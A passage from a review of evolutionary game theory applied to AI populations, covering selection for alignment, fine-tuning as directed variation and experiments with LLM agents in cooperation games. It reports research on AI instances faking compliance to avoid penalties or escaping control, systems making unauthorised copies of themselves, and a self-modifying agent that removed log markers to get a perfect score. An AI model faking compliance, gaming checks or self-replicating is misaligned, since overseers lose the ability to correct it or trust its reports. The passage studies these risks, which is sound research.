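or full alignment if p is larger than c. With a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a cost of 10 per cent, the fastest-growing lineage has 20 per cent of its instances aligned. If m is 1.1 and h is 1, this lineage grows by about 4 per cent per cycle in the long run. A fully aligned lineage shrinks by 1 per cent, and a fully self-directed one disappears at the first shock. The aligned instances spread the lineage's risk, much as the cautious offspring did in the earlier example of bet-hedging.

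In practice, people make mistakes about which instances deserve help, and AI systems may be able to recover by themselves. Let s be the targeting accuracy, so that humans restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Let k be the lineage's capacity to repair itself divided by the human capacity to repair it. The best share becomes

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1),

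or zero if this is negative. The first subtraction reflects help that goes to self-directed instances by mistake, and the second reflects repairs that need no human help. With the same values of p and c as before:

| Targeting accuracy, s | Self-repair relative to human repair, k | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0 | 20% |
| **95%** | 0 | 15% |
| **95%** | 0.1 | 4% |
| **85%** | 0 | 0 |
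| **100%** | 0.21 | 0 |

Selection favours no alignment if targeting accuracy is below about 85.5 per cent, even when AI systems depend entirely on humans for repair. It also favours none if self-repair exceeds about a fifth of human capacity, however accurately people target their help. In general, the limit on accuracy is ((1 − p)c + p)/((1 − p)c + 2p), and the limit on self-repair, k, is p/((1 − p)c).

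Neither limit applies if people also reward aligned instances well enough in normal times. Suppose a reward adds a fraction B to an instance's normal output, and people distribute rewards as accurately as repairs. Full alignment then grows fastest if (2s − 1)B is at least c. With 95 per cent accuracy and a cost of 10 per cent, a reward of about 11 per cent is enough. Everyday rewards for useful work could therefore matter more than help after rare disasters.

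A benefit that reaches every lineage gives the lineage that produced it no advantage over the others. If aligned instances improve public health, and a healthier population then buys more AI services of every kind, self-directed lineages gain as much as the aligned lineage that did the work.

Lo and Zhao also examine how the conditions for alignment could disappear. If the number of AI instances grows while the human capacity for repair stays fixed, each instance receives less help and k rises. With perfect targeting and k starting at 0.05, a fourfold increase in the AI population nearly eliminates the incentive to align. Targeting can also decline, because checking how AI systems behave takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally from the result, people who skip the checks do better than those who do them.

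Aligning only some AI instances may also fail to prevent human decline. If a self-directed instance harms human population growth as much as an aligned one helps it, at least half of the instances must be aligned to prevent that decline once AI systems far outnumber people, and 20 per cent falls well short. Lo and Zhao find that AI systems cannot drive the human population to zero if they cannot repair themselves, because a shrinking human population would be less able to restore them. That protection can disappear once AI systems can grow without human help.

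These results rest on the strong assumptions that instances of a lineage choose their actions independently and, in most of the analysis, that the population moves immediately to the share that grows fastest. If all instances of a lineage act alike in each cycle, the lineage cannot spread its risk. In the example with perfect targeting, self-repair at 0.6 per cent of human capacity is then enough for full self-direction to outgrow full alignment. The model also leaves out the companies that decide which systems to run, and treats people's willingness to check AI behaviour as an inherited trait.

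The values of p, c and s are guesses, because there is no record of failures that match the model's shocks. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative. With no self-repair and no rewards, selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4 per cent of the combinations. Adding a reward of 20 per cent raised that share to 36 per cent. They warn against reading either figure as a probability. The conclusion that benefits must go selectively to the lineages that earn them is much more secure than any of the numbers.

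### Who controls reproduction?

How much of this applies to current systems depends on who decides which models multiply. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios in a paper on AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, whose abstract The Living Library reprinted. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Müller and colleagues argue that the ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple digital systems, and they propose restricting replication.

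The adoption and retirement described above belong to the breeder scenario, which Boudry considers safe so far. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he argues that selection need not produce selfish or dangerous systems, because the outcome depends on which traits are selected for and who controls reproduction. Dog breeders, for example, can select for docility.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can also go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and rare failures may not show up in tests. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this carries some risk but points out that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

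Boudry also denies that a deployed language model's future spread depends on how well it deceives anyone. This is doubtful if fitness means adoption. A model that hides its mistakes convincingly may keep customers that a more candid one would lose, and developers may then build its successor from it, so the trait can spread even if no model intends it to.

Lo and Zhao show how control can favour such a trait. In their example, humans reduce the copying of instances that they judge to be self-directed, but they misjudge one in ten. Genuine compliance reduces an instance's growth by 10 per cent, faking compliance by 15 per cent and escaping control by 20 per cent. Compliant instances multiply fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a penalised instance's copies. Below that range, openly self-directed instances multiply fastest. Above it, instances that fake compliance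 do, because they avoid the penalty entirely, while some compliant instances receive it by mistake.

Alignment established by control can also fade once control ends. Suppose that full alignment reduces fitness by 5 per cent per cycle, shocks are rare and people help all instances equally. Over 50 cycles, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8 per cent of its initial value.

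The sharpest disagreement is about how close an ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt or made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry replies that today's systems are fully domesticated, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

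Regulators would still have to recognise the change from one scenario to the other. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for a reproducible way to measure when a deployed system has become able to evolve. Lo and Zhao's ratio of self-repair to human repair is one candidate measure, but they list the capacity for self-repair among quantities that are hard to estimate.

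## What changes when agents are altered by fine-tuning?

Developers decide how many copies of an AI model run, and they also change the models themselves. Fine-tuning continues a trained model's training on a smaller set of examples, or on ratings of its answers, and so adjusts its weights. It supplies new variants, as mutation does, but it differs from the mutation in the earlier sections in four ways:

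- Developers aim it at a target, such as fewer coding errors. Mutations arise without regard to whether they help.
- A single round can change behaviour a great deal.
- The new weights can reach every instance on the same day.
- Later versions inherit what the model learned, whereas an animal that learns to find food does not pass the skill on through its genes.

Directed variation is variation that someone introduces to improve performance. Inheritance of acquired improvements is called Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Dalla Riva applies the term to language models because engineers observe a model's failures and design changes to correct them.

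### How fine-tuned models differ from their parents

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studies 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Many developers record which model they started from, so Laufer and colleagues could draw family trees. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models in five generations. They used each model's metadata, including its licence, task and supported languages, as a stand-in for DNA.

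Members of a family resembled one another more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent. Random mutation would normally produce the opposite. Suppose that each child changes a trait with probability μ, always to the same new value. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − μ, and two siblings match each other with probability

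(1 − μ)² + μ².

Siblings match more often than parent and child only if μ, the probability that a child changes, is above one half. If eight in ten children make the same change, siblings match 68 per cent of the time, and parent and child 20 per cent. If the changes were scattered over many values, μ would have to be even higher.

Individual traits also changed mostly in one direction. About 15 per cent of children had a different licence from their parent, and 23 per cent had a different task. Laufer and colleagues could arrange the 20 most common licences in an order that 84 per cent of the changes followed, whereas random changes would follow any given order about half the time. A similar ordering of tasks fitted 95 per cent of changes. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Descendants also supported fewer languages, usually keeping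 English, and their documentation was about half as long.

This is good evidence that developers change the labels on models in consistent directions, but weaker evidence about behaviour, because the study did not compare weights or test what the models do. Software may also explain some of the resemblance between siblings. About 30 per cent of derived models had documentation with phrases such as "automatically generated", so models made with the same software package can share text without behaving alike. Consistent changes also need not be improvements, since a permissive licence may suit the developer without making the model better at its task.

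### Mutation rates that respond to payoffs

In the replicator–mutator equation, the probability qⱼᵢ that the offspring of a type-j agent is of type i is constant. Constant probabilities can represent a one-way tendency, like the one towards permissive licences, but not one that reverses when payoffs change. In Hawk–Dove, for example, developers who want high payoffs would fine-tune agents towards Hawk while Hawks are rare and towards Dove once Hawks are common.

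One repair is to let the probabilities depend on payoffs. For any two different types, let

qⱼᵢ = k[πᵢ − πⱼ]₊,

so that agents change only towards a strategy that earns more. With k = 0.01 and the background birth rate of 3 used earlier, Hawks appear in a population of Doves at a rate of 0.04, the same as when one offspring in a hundred was of the other type. But this kind of mutation stops when the payoffs are equal. The population therefore settles at exactly one third Hawks, instead of the 35 per cent that undirected mutation produced.

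The new terms add Smith's pairwise comparison protocol to the replicator equation, apart from a factor for the parent's birth rate. As with the earlier mixture of the two rules, the population can rest only at Nash equilibria, but a strictly dominated strategy can survive even when every change is aimed at a higher payoff.

Developers can also fine-tune agents already in use, which involves no births. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) includes mutation at birth and a separate term for players who change strategy at a fixed rate. That rate would have to depend on payoffs to represent fine-tuning.

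### Large steps and simultaneous mutants

The canonical equation assumes small mutations that are equally likely in both directions. If every step goes in the favoured direction, the equation's factor of ½ disappears and evolution is twice as fast. Releasing many copies at once makes a larger difference, because a lone mutant usually dies out by chance, while a new version that starts with thousands of instances hardly faces that risk. If a developer releases r updates per unit of time, and each moves all the instances by Δ in the favoured direction, the trait changes at rate rΔ, however weak selection is.

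In the snowdrift game, small random mutations took about 580,000 units of time to halve the distance between the agents' investment and 0.6. A developer whose updates each close 30 per cent of the remaining distance would halve it in two updates. A provider that ran every agent could instead fine-tune them all to invest 0.93, because everyone earns the most when all invest that amount. If another provider then introduced agents that invested less, they would do better than the rest.

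When fine-tuning changes agents in large steps, the selection gradient is not enough. A modeller has to calculate the invasion fitness of each proposed version, and that of the old version once the new one is common.

The ESS test considers one rare mutant strategy at a time, but a developer who fine-tunes a model for five customers may release five new strategies in the same week. Together they may cross an invasion barrier that each alone would have stayed below, like the groups of Hare hunters that arrived in quick succession.

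*Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) shows that an ESS can fail when two kinds of mutant arrive together, and defines a stricter property for any number of them. If a strategy withstands every pair of mutants as long as each stays below some fixed share of the population, it also withstands any m mutants as long as each stays below that share divided by m. The stricter property still requires the mutants to be rare. An update that reaches most of the population at once is not an invasion, and the modeller has to start again from the new shares, as after a mass replacement.

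### Selection, learning and search

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compared the speed of adaptation under three mechanisms after a permanent change in the environment. They call the mechanisms Darwinian (selection only), Lamarckian (selection and inherited learning) and agent-directed (selection, learning and a search among variants).

In each generation, every individual chooses action a or action b. Action a succeeds with probability p, and otherwise b succeeds. Everyone who chose the successful action leaves m offspring, and everyone else leaves none. If a fraction f of a lineage chooses a, the lineage multiplies by mf or by m(1 − f), so its long-run growth rate is

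ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is highest when f = p, because spreading the risk pays, as in the earlier example of bet-hedging. The growth that a lineage loses by using some other f is

R(f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)),

which Lo and Zhao call growth regret.

Suppose that p rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A lineage that stays at 0.5 has a regret of 0.193, so its growth factor per generation is only about 82 per cent of the best possible lineage's. A small share q₀ of the population already uses 0.8 and keeps doing so, and the mechanisms differ in what the rest of the population does.

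In the Darwinian case, unadapted individuals stay at 0.5. The ratio of adapted to unadapted individuals grows at an average rate of 0.193 per generation, so the gap between the population's average behaviour and the best behaviour, 0.8, eventually shrinks at that rate. Near the best behaviour, regret is proportional to the square of the gap, so regret falls twice as fast, at about 0.39 per generation. But the adapted type first has to become common, which to leading order takes ln(1/q₀)/0.193 generations, where q₀ is its initial share. This is about 36 generations if it starts at one in a thousand. If q₀ is zero, the population never adapts, because the analysis leaves out mutation.

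In the **Lamarckian** case, the others close a fraction λ of their remaining gap in each generation and pass on the result. Regret then falls at the rate −2 ln(1 − λ), which is about 0.71 if λ is 30 per cent. Adaptation doesn't depend on a rare type spreading, so it occurs even if q₀ is zero.

**Agent-directed.** Before learning, the agent produces n variants of its current behaviour. Each closes a random fraction of the gap, with all values between 0 and a limit ρ equally likely. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the target, and learning closes a fraction λ of what remains. If U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, search adds twice the expected value of −ln(1 − ρU) to the Lamarckian rate. In the easiest case, where ρ = 1, this expected value is

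1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For five variants it is 2.28, so regret falls at 0.71 + 2 × 2.28 ≈ 5.3.

The table applies these formulas to the example, with an adapted type that starts at one in a thousand. The last column gives the approximate time until regret falls to 1 per cent of its initial value.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Generations to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| **Darwinian** | 0.39 | 50 |
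| **Lamarckian, λ = 0.3** | 0.71 | 7 |
| **Agent-directed, five variants, ρ = 0.5** | 1.8 | 3 or 4 |
| **Agent-directed, five variants, ρ = 1** | 5.3 | 1 or 2 |

When ρ is below 1, trying more variants can raise the rate only up to a limit. If no variant can close more than half of the gap, the rate in this example stays below 2.1 no matter how many variants the agent tries.

Selection continues under all three mechanisms, but it does not contribute to the long-run rate once the other lineages can learn, because the adapted lineage loses its advantage as their behaviour approaches 0.8. Weak learning can therefore make the long-run rate lower than under selection alone. Lo and Zhao prove that the Lamarckian rate exceeds the Darwinian one if λ is above 1 − e⁻ᴿ, where R is the initial regret of the unadapted lineage. Here the threshold is about 17.5 per cent. If λ is 10 per cent, the long-run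 rate is only 0.21, but regret still reaches 1 per cent in about 24 generations because the population does not have to wait for the adapted type.

Lo and Zhao also simulated a smaller change, from 0.4 to 0.6, with an adapted type that started at one in 10,000, λ at 10 per cent and ρ at 0.5. Reducing regret to 1 per cent took an average of 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with learning, and 6.2 when the agent also tried one variant per generation. Trying twenty variants per generation reduced the average only to 3.7.

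These figures are numbers of generations, and a generation with more variants needs more computing. Suppose that producing and testing a variant takes a twentieth as much computing as the learning step, and that λ is 10 per cent. The number of variants that minimises total computing is then nine if ρ is 1, five if ρ is 0.5 and three if ρ is 0.2. An agent that minimises computing therefore tries fewer variants on harder problems.

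### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Suppose that the evaluator rewards a behaviour of 0.7, although 0.8 is still best. Search and learning both move the agent towards 0.7. Regret measured against 0.7 falls at the same rate as before, 5.3, so the problem does not show in the test scores. True regret falls from 0.193 to 0.026 and stops there. Trying more variants only brings the agent to 0.7 sooner.

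In this case the agent still ends up better off than at 0.5. If the evaluator instead rewarded 0.3, true regret would rise from 0.193 to 0.534, and the loss would occur sooner with more search.

Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code. Its developers used markers in the logs to detect when an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

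Selection can correct the error if it acts on real outcomes. The lineage that has always used 0.8 outgrows the one that settled at 0.7, and the population's true regret eventually shrinks exponentially at a rate of twice 0.026, or about 0.05 per generation. If the better lineage starts at one in a thousand, it needs roughly 270 generations to become common. When the evaluator's target is 0.79, it needs more than 22,000 generations, although the loss per generation is then very small.

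This correction works only if someone keeps a lineage that the faulty evaluator has not altered and real results decide which lineage spreads. If a company uses the same score to fine-tune its models and to choose which to deploy, selection also favours 0.7, and nothing brings the population back. Dalla Riva's claim that directed engineering merely speeds up evolution towards the same end point does not cover such cases, because it holds only while engineers do not change the objective. Testing models on outcomes not used in their fine-tuning would give selection some of the independence that the theorem relies on.

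### Do variants always move in the right direction?

The most doubtful premise in Lo and Zhao's comparison is that every variant moves towards the target and none overshoots it, even though the agent does not need to know where the target is. If each variant were instead equally likely to move towards or away from the target, and the evaluator could reject them all and keep the parent, the rate with five variants in the easiest case would fall from 5.3 to about 3.9. Bad variants therefore do limited harm as long as the evaluator reliably recognises them.

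A change is harder to evaluate when it affects many tasks. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and had an AI system edit its harness (the prompts, tools and control steps around the model). Many edits improved performance on a few tasks but lowered it on the full benchmark. They therefore accept an edit only if the total gain is positive and the losses on other tasks stay below a limit. They sort the resulting versions into those that keep everything the parent could solve, those that only lose some of it, and those that trade some tasks for others. A single measure of distance from the target, which every variant reduces, cannot represent such trades. The study did not involve fine-tuning, so it does not show how often fine-tuning has the same effect.

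Zhang and colleagues also retest promising versions, because one lucky run can look like an improvement. Such errors do not occur with Lo and Zhao's evaluator. Searching among more variants makes them worse. If five variants are equally good and luck typically moves a test score by 2 points, the best of the five scores will on average be about 2.3 points too high.

Their analysis also keeps λ, ρ and the number of variants the same in every generation, so it does not predict how fast an AI system would improve if each version were better than the last at improving itself.

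Finally, an individual's success depends only on its own action and the environment, so the best action stays the same as the population approaches it, whereas in a game it can change with what the others do. Suppose that all the agents in a Hawk–Dove population are copies of one model that plays Hawk with probability 0.1. After each round, the developer fine-tunes the model 30 per cent of the way towards the current best reply. The probability rises to 0.37, which makes Dove the best reply, then falls to 0.26 and rises to 0.48. It never settles at the equilibrium of one third, but keeps moving between about 0.23 and 0.53. In such a game, smaller updates eventually bring the model closer to the equilibrium. With updates of 3 per cent, the probability would end up staying between about 0.32 and 0.35.

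## What have experiments with selected populations of AI agents found?

Researchers have applied evolutionary dynamics to language-model agents in two ways. Some let a fixed set of agents play one another, record the payoffs in a matrix and use the replicator equation to calculate how each agent's share of the population would change. Others simulate selection over many generations, replacing unsuccessful agents, or the instructions they follow, with successful ones.

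### Calculating selection from measured payoffs

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models were told to maximise their own points in four games where cooperating helps the group but hurts the individual, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Every combination of models played three times. The study then ran a discrete replicator equation for 1,000 steps, starting with an equal share of each model.

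They compared the plain games with versions that can make cooperation an equilibrium. Under repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round. Under mediation, players can let a mediator, whose rules they all know, choose their move. Under contracts, players can agree on payments that depend on what each player does. The table gives the population's average payoff, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

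| | Equal shares | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain game** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

No model changed its behaviour during the 1,000 steps, so the averages moved only because the models' shares of the population changed. In the plain games, GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated often, so it earned the least and lost its share. Under mediation, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator, which hindered cooperation, and selection removed them.

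A model's success in the starting mixture was a poor predictor of its later success. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when all models had equal shares and the second-lowest at the end. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 across the four games with contracts when all six models were present. That is more than the full-cooperation payoff, which a player can exceed only at others' expense, and Gemini earned 1.00 once the weaker models had gone. A ranking of models by average payoff therefore applies only to the mixture it came from.

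Tewolde and colleagues also report what each model would earn against the final population. For a model that has died out, this payoff serves as its invasion fitness. Under mediation, GPT-4o would earn 0.25 while the residents earn 1.00, so it could not return.

The calculation assumes that a model's payoff against a given opponent does not depend on each model's share of the population. This is reasonable when the models do not change and play separate matches. The assumption failed in a version where players changed partners every round and could see one another's records. A model's payoff then depended on everyone its partners had met, so Tewolde and colleagues could not build a payoff matrix for that version.

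Each combination also had only three matches, so the results may contain errors, which the replicator equation can magnify. A measurement error that gives one model a growth advantage of 1 per cent per step over a rival multiplies its share relative to the rival's by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. The recovery of cooperation appears in the averages over all four games, so it is a more reliable finding than the identity of the winning model. The calculation started only from equal shares, and a population made up mostly of weaker models might reach a different outcome.

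The starting point did matter for Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Their agents all used one model, Kimi-K2, and differed only in their instructions. Some had to maximise their payoff, some had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some had to use deception where it helped. Each agent wrote a program to play on its behalf, and each program could read its opponent's code. The agents played ten games in each run and rewrote their programs between games in response to what they had seen. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner averaged the payoffs over ten runs of each pairing and applied the replicator equation to the resulting matrix. (The paper prints the equation without its brackets but describes it correctly in words.)

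In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable, like Stag and Hare in the stag hunt. The other game was the Coin Game, in which players on a grid gain 1 point for each coin they collect and lose 2 whenever their opponent takes a coin of their colour. In that game, agents that maximised their own payoff took over from every mixed starting population. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like Tit-for-Tat are easy to program.

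Each entry in their matrix summarises a long relationship in which two agents adapt to each other. If agents met a new opponent after every game, the payoffs could differ, and so could the stable states.

### Users who copy successful users

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Each user's type combined a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) with an attitude (Collective or Selfish). For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies per attitude and turned them into programs, so the simulation could run without calling the models again.

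In each generation, users play at least four games in random groups. Each then looks at one other user and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ),

where d is the other user's payoff minus their own, on a scale from 0 to 1. Users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time, and a gap of 0.1 raises the probability only to 52.5 per cent. The difference between the two directions of copying is about d/2, so the mean dynamic is close to the replicator equation at half speed. The model and the attitude also each have a 0.25 per cent chance of mutating. Willis and colleagues ran 2,000 generations 100 times and averaged the last 100 generations.

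The experiments used three games. In the public goods game, the group's contributions double and everyone shares the result equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half contribute. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. Welfare in the table runs from 0 per cent (the lowest possible total payoff) to 100 per cent (the highest).

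| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Common resource** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Without selection, half of the users would be Collective on average, because mutation is equally likely to produce either attitude. The Collective share was below half in five of the six cases, so selection favoured Selfish users in those cases. Willis and colleagues suggest that competition between groups sustained Collective users in small groups, because a group of four is sometimes entirely Collective and does very well. But in the public goods game their share was still only 40 per cent, so this effect weakened the selection against them without reversing it.

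Group size also changes the payoffs in the public goods game. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back 2/4 = 0.5 in a group of four, but 2/64 ≈ 0.03 in a group of 64. The net loss from contributing almost doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97, so the number of players is not the only reason for the poor results in large groups.

In the public goods game, the type that spread served the population poorly. Groups made up entirely of GPT's Selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result, while groups made up entirely of Gemini's still achieved good welfare. Yet in groups of 64, Selfish users of GPT reached 65 per cent of the population and Selfish users of Gemini only 16 per cent.

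### Twelve agents in a repeated dilemma

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used a much smaller population and reached a more hopeful result. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) each wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Each agent inherited one of these three attitudes and, for each match, drew one of the 25 strategies for that attitude at random.

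The twelve agents evolve by a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and each offspring replaces a random agent, until only one attitude is left. Without selection, each attitude's probability of taking over would equal its starting share. The table compares these probabilities with the range of results across the twelve combinations of model and prompt, each run 500 times. In the noisy version, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

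| Aggressive agents at the start | Takeovers expected without selection | Takeovers, no noise | Takeovers, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 of 12** | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| **8 of 12** | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without noise, selection worked against aggressive agents in every combination, though in one case by only 2 percentage points. Noise helped them, and when they started as the majority they exceeded 67 per cent in three combinations. (Zúñiga Bolívar's text counts two, but the results also include 70 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro with one of the prompts.)

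The measured payoffs explain much of the variation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the default prompt, they were:

| | against Aggressive | against Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| **Cooperative** | 1.89 | 2.98 |

Cooperative strategies earn more than aggressive ones against both cooperative and aggressive opponents, so they dominate. When the prompt presented the game to Gemini 2.5 Flash as a real-world scenario, aggressive strategies earned more than cooperative ones against aggressive opponents, but less against cooperative opponents. Leaving out neutral agents, cooperative agents then needed to make up about 28 per cent of the population to have the advantage. When eight of the twelve agents were aggressive, the other four started just above that share, and aggressive agents took over in 65 per cent of runs, about as often as they would by chance.

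Cooperation won partly because the models wrote poor aggressive strategies. When Claude criticised and revised its own strategies, its aggressive agents' payoffs rose from 1.0–1.9 to 2.4–2.8. The aggressive agents then took over in 23 per cent of runs that began with equal numbers, up from 2 per cent.

Zúñiga Bolívar used only one set of 25 strategies for each combination, so the 500 runs give a precise estimate of how much the results vary by chance in the Moran process, but not of how much they would vary if the model wrote a new set. Each population contained strategies from only one model, so the results compare what happens within populations of Claude or Gemini agents and do not show which would win if they competed.

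### Selection or biased rewriting?

In the experiments described so far, the agents' strategies or instructions were fixed before selection began. Analysis is harder when a language model writes new strategies in every generation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had such agents play a donor game, in which one agent gives up resources so that another gains more. In each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and gave advice to new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those based on Gemini 1.5.

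Strategies may become more generous without selection, because a model that repeatedly rewrites them may make them slightly more generous each time. This bias pushes every run in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out over many runs as the effects of random drift tend to. Adding more runs only makes it look more like selection. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged they could not rule out this explanation.

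Pilgrim and colleagues therefore added a neutral condition, in which they still copied agents with changes but chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy. Any consistent trend in this condition must come from the changes made during copying.

In the simulations, twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors had no penalty, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market, and a new agent replaced each one. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by revising that of a parent drawn at random from the five most profitable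 survivors. In the neutral condition, two agents chosen at random left each round, and any agent could be a parent. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors cost money** | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| **Tokens cost money** | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| **Neutral** | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Compared with the neutral populations, selection raised accuracy by 27 percentage points in the first market and lowered it by 57 in the second. Without that comparison, the rise would have seemed to be 57 points and the fall 27. Accuracy's rise in the neutral condition was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, so the bias itself is uncertain. But the neutral comparison does change the conclusion about tokens per answer, which rose significantly when errors cost money but did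 not end significantly above the neutral figure. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore do not attribute that increase to selection.

The neutral comparison may be too strict for that market. On average, only 0.74 agents went bankrupt there each round, so its prompts went through fewer rewrites than the neutral ones and had fewer chances to accumulate bias. When tokens cost money, 1.99 agents went bankrupt per round, almost the same as in the neutral condition.

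Accuracy collapsed even though the payoff rules did not reward wrong answers. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and also got more answers right, so selection against token use also removed the more accurate agents. Across all the agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. The surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents did not know the payoff rules and received no feedback, so they could not have planned the change.

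The market is not a game in the sense used in earlier sections, because an agent's income depends only on its own answers. It therefore tests whether prompts respond to selection, but not whether a rare strategy can invade. Selection was also unfinished after 25 rounds. An agent that uses 160 tokens per answer still loses 60 units a round.

### Fixed models and an evolutionary baseline

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about using the behaviour of existing models, without running selection, to predict how a population will evolve. Five models played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each against a copy of itself. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

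The scale of the payoffs affects the outcome in a finite population of imitators, although the replicator equation predicts the same path at every scale. If agents copy others by the rule in Willis and colleagues' simulation, multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as making users ten times as sensitive to a given payoff gap. Han and colleagues calculated the long-run result for 100 imitators with four strategies, including Tit-for-Tat and Always Defect. At the smallest scale, copying was almost random and the strategies coexisted. When the payoffs were multiplied by 0.25 or more, Always Defect had between 45 and 100 per cent of the population. Its share was higher at the largest scale than at the smallest in all 80 versions of the calculation.

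The language models as a group, by contrast, defected less as payoffs grew, mainly because of GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent. Qwen, however, became slightly less cooperative as payoffs grew. At payoff scaling factors of 0.25 and above, the models' play resembled Always Defect in only 26 to 31 per cent of cases.

Nobody selected these models for their payoffs in the game, so this gap is not evidence that selection favours cooperation among AI agents. Han and colleagues treat the gap as a description of two different things, competition between strategies and the habits of fixed agents.

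Their results also complicate the use of measured payoff matrices. If the models play differently when the payoffs are larger, measuring the matrix at a larger scale will change the proportions between its entries, and perhaps the winner.

Instructions can be equally unreliable. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told that they were selfish than when told that they were cooperative, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Researchers who select on attitudes therefore need to check how the labels affect what the agents do. Willis and colleagues and Zúñiga Bolívar both checked, and their labels worked as intended.

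### Why the results disagree

Both studies that select on attitudes include GPT-5.4 Mini. It was the most cooperative of Zúñiga Bolívar's four models, and cooperative agents took over in up to 70 per cent of its runs. But in Willis and colleagues' groups of 64, its Selfish users took over most of the population in two of the three games.

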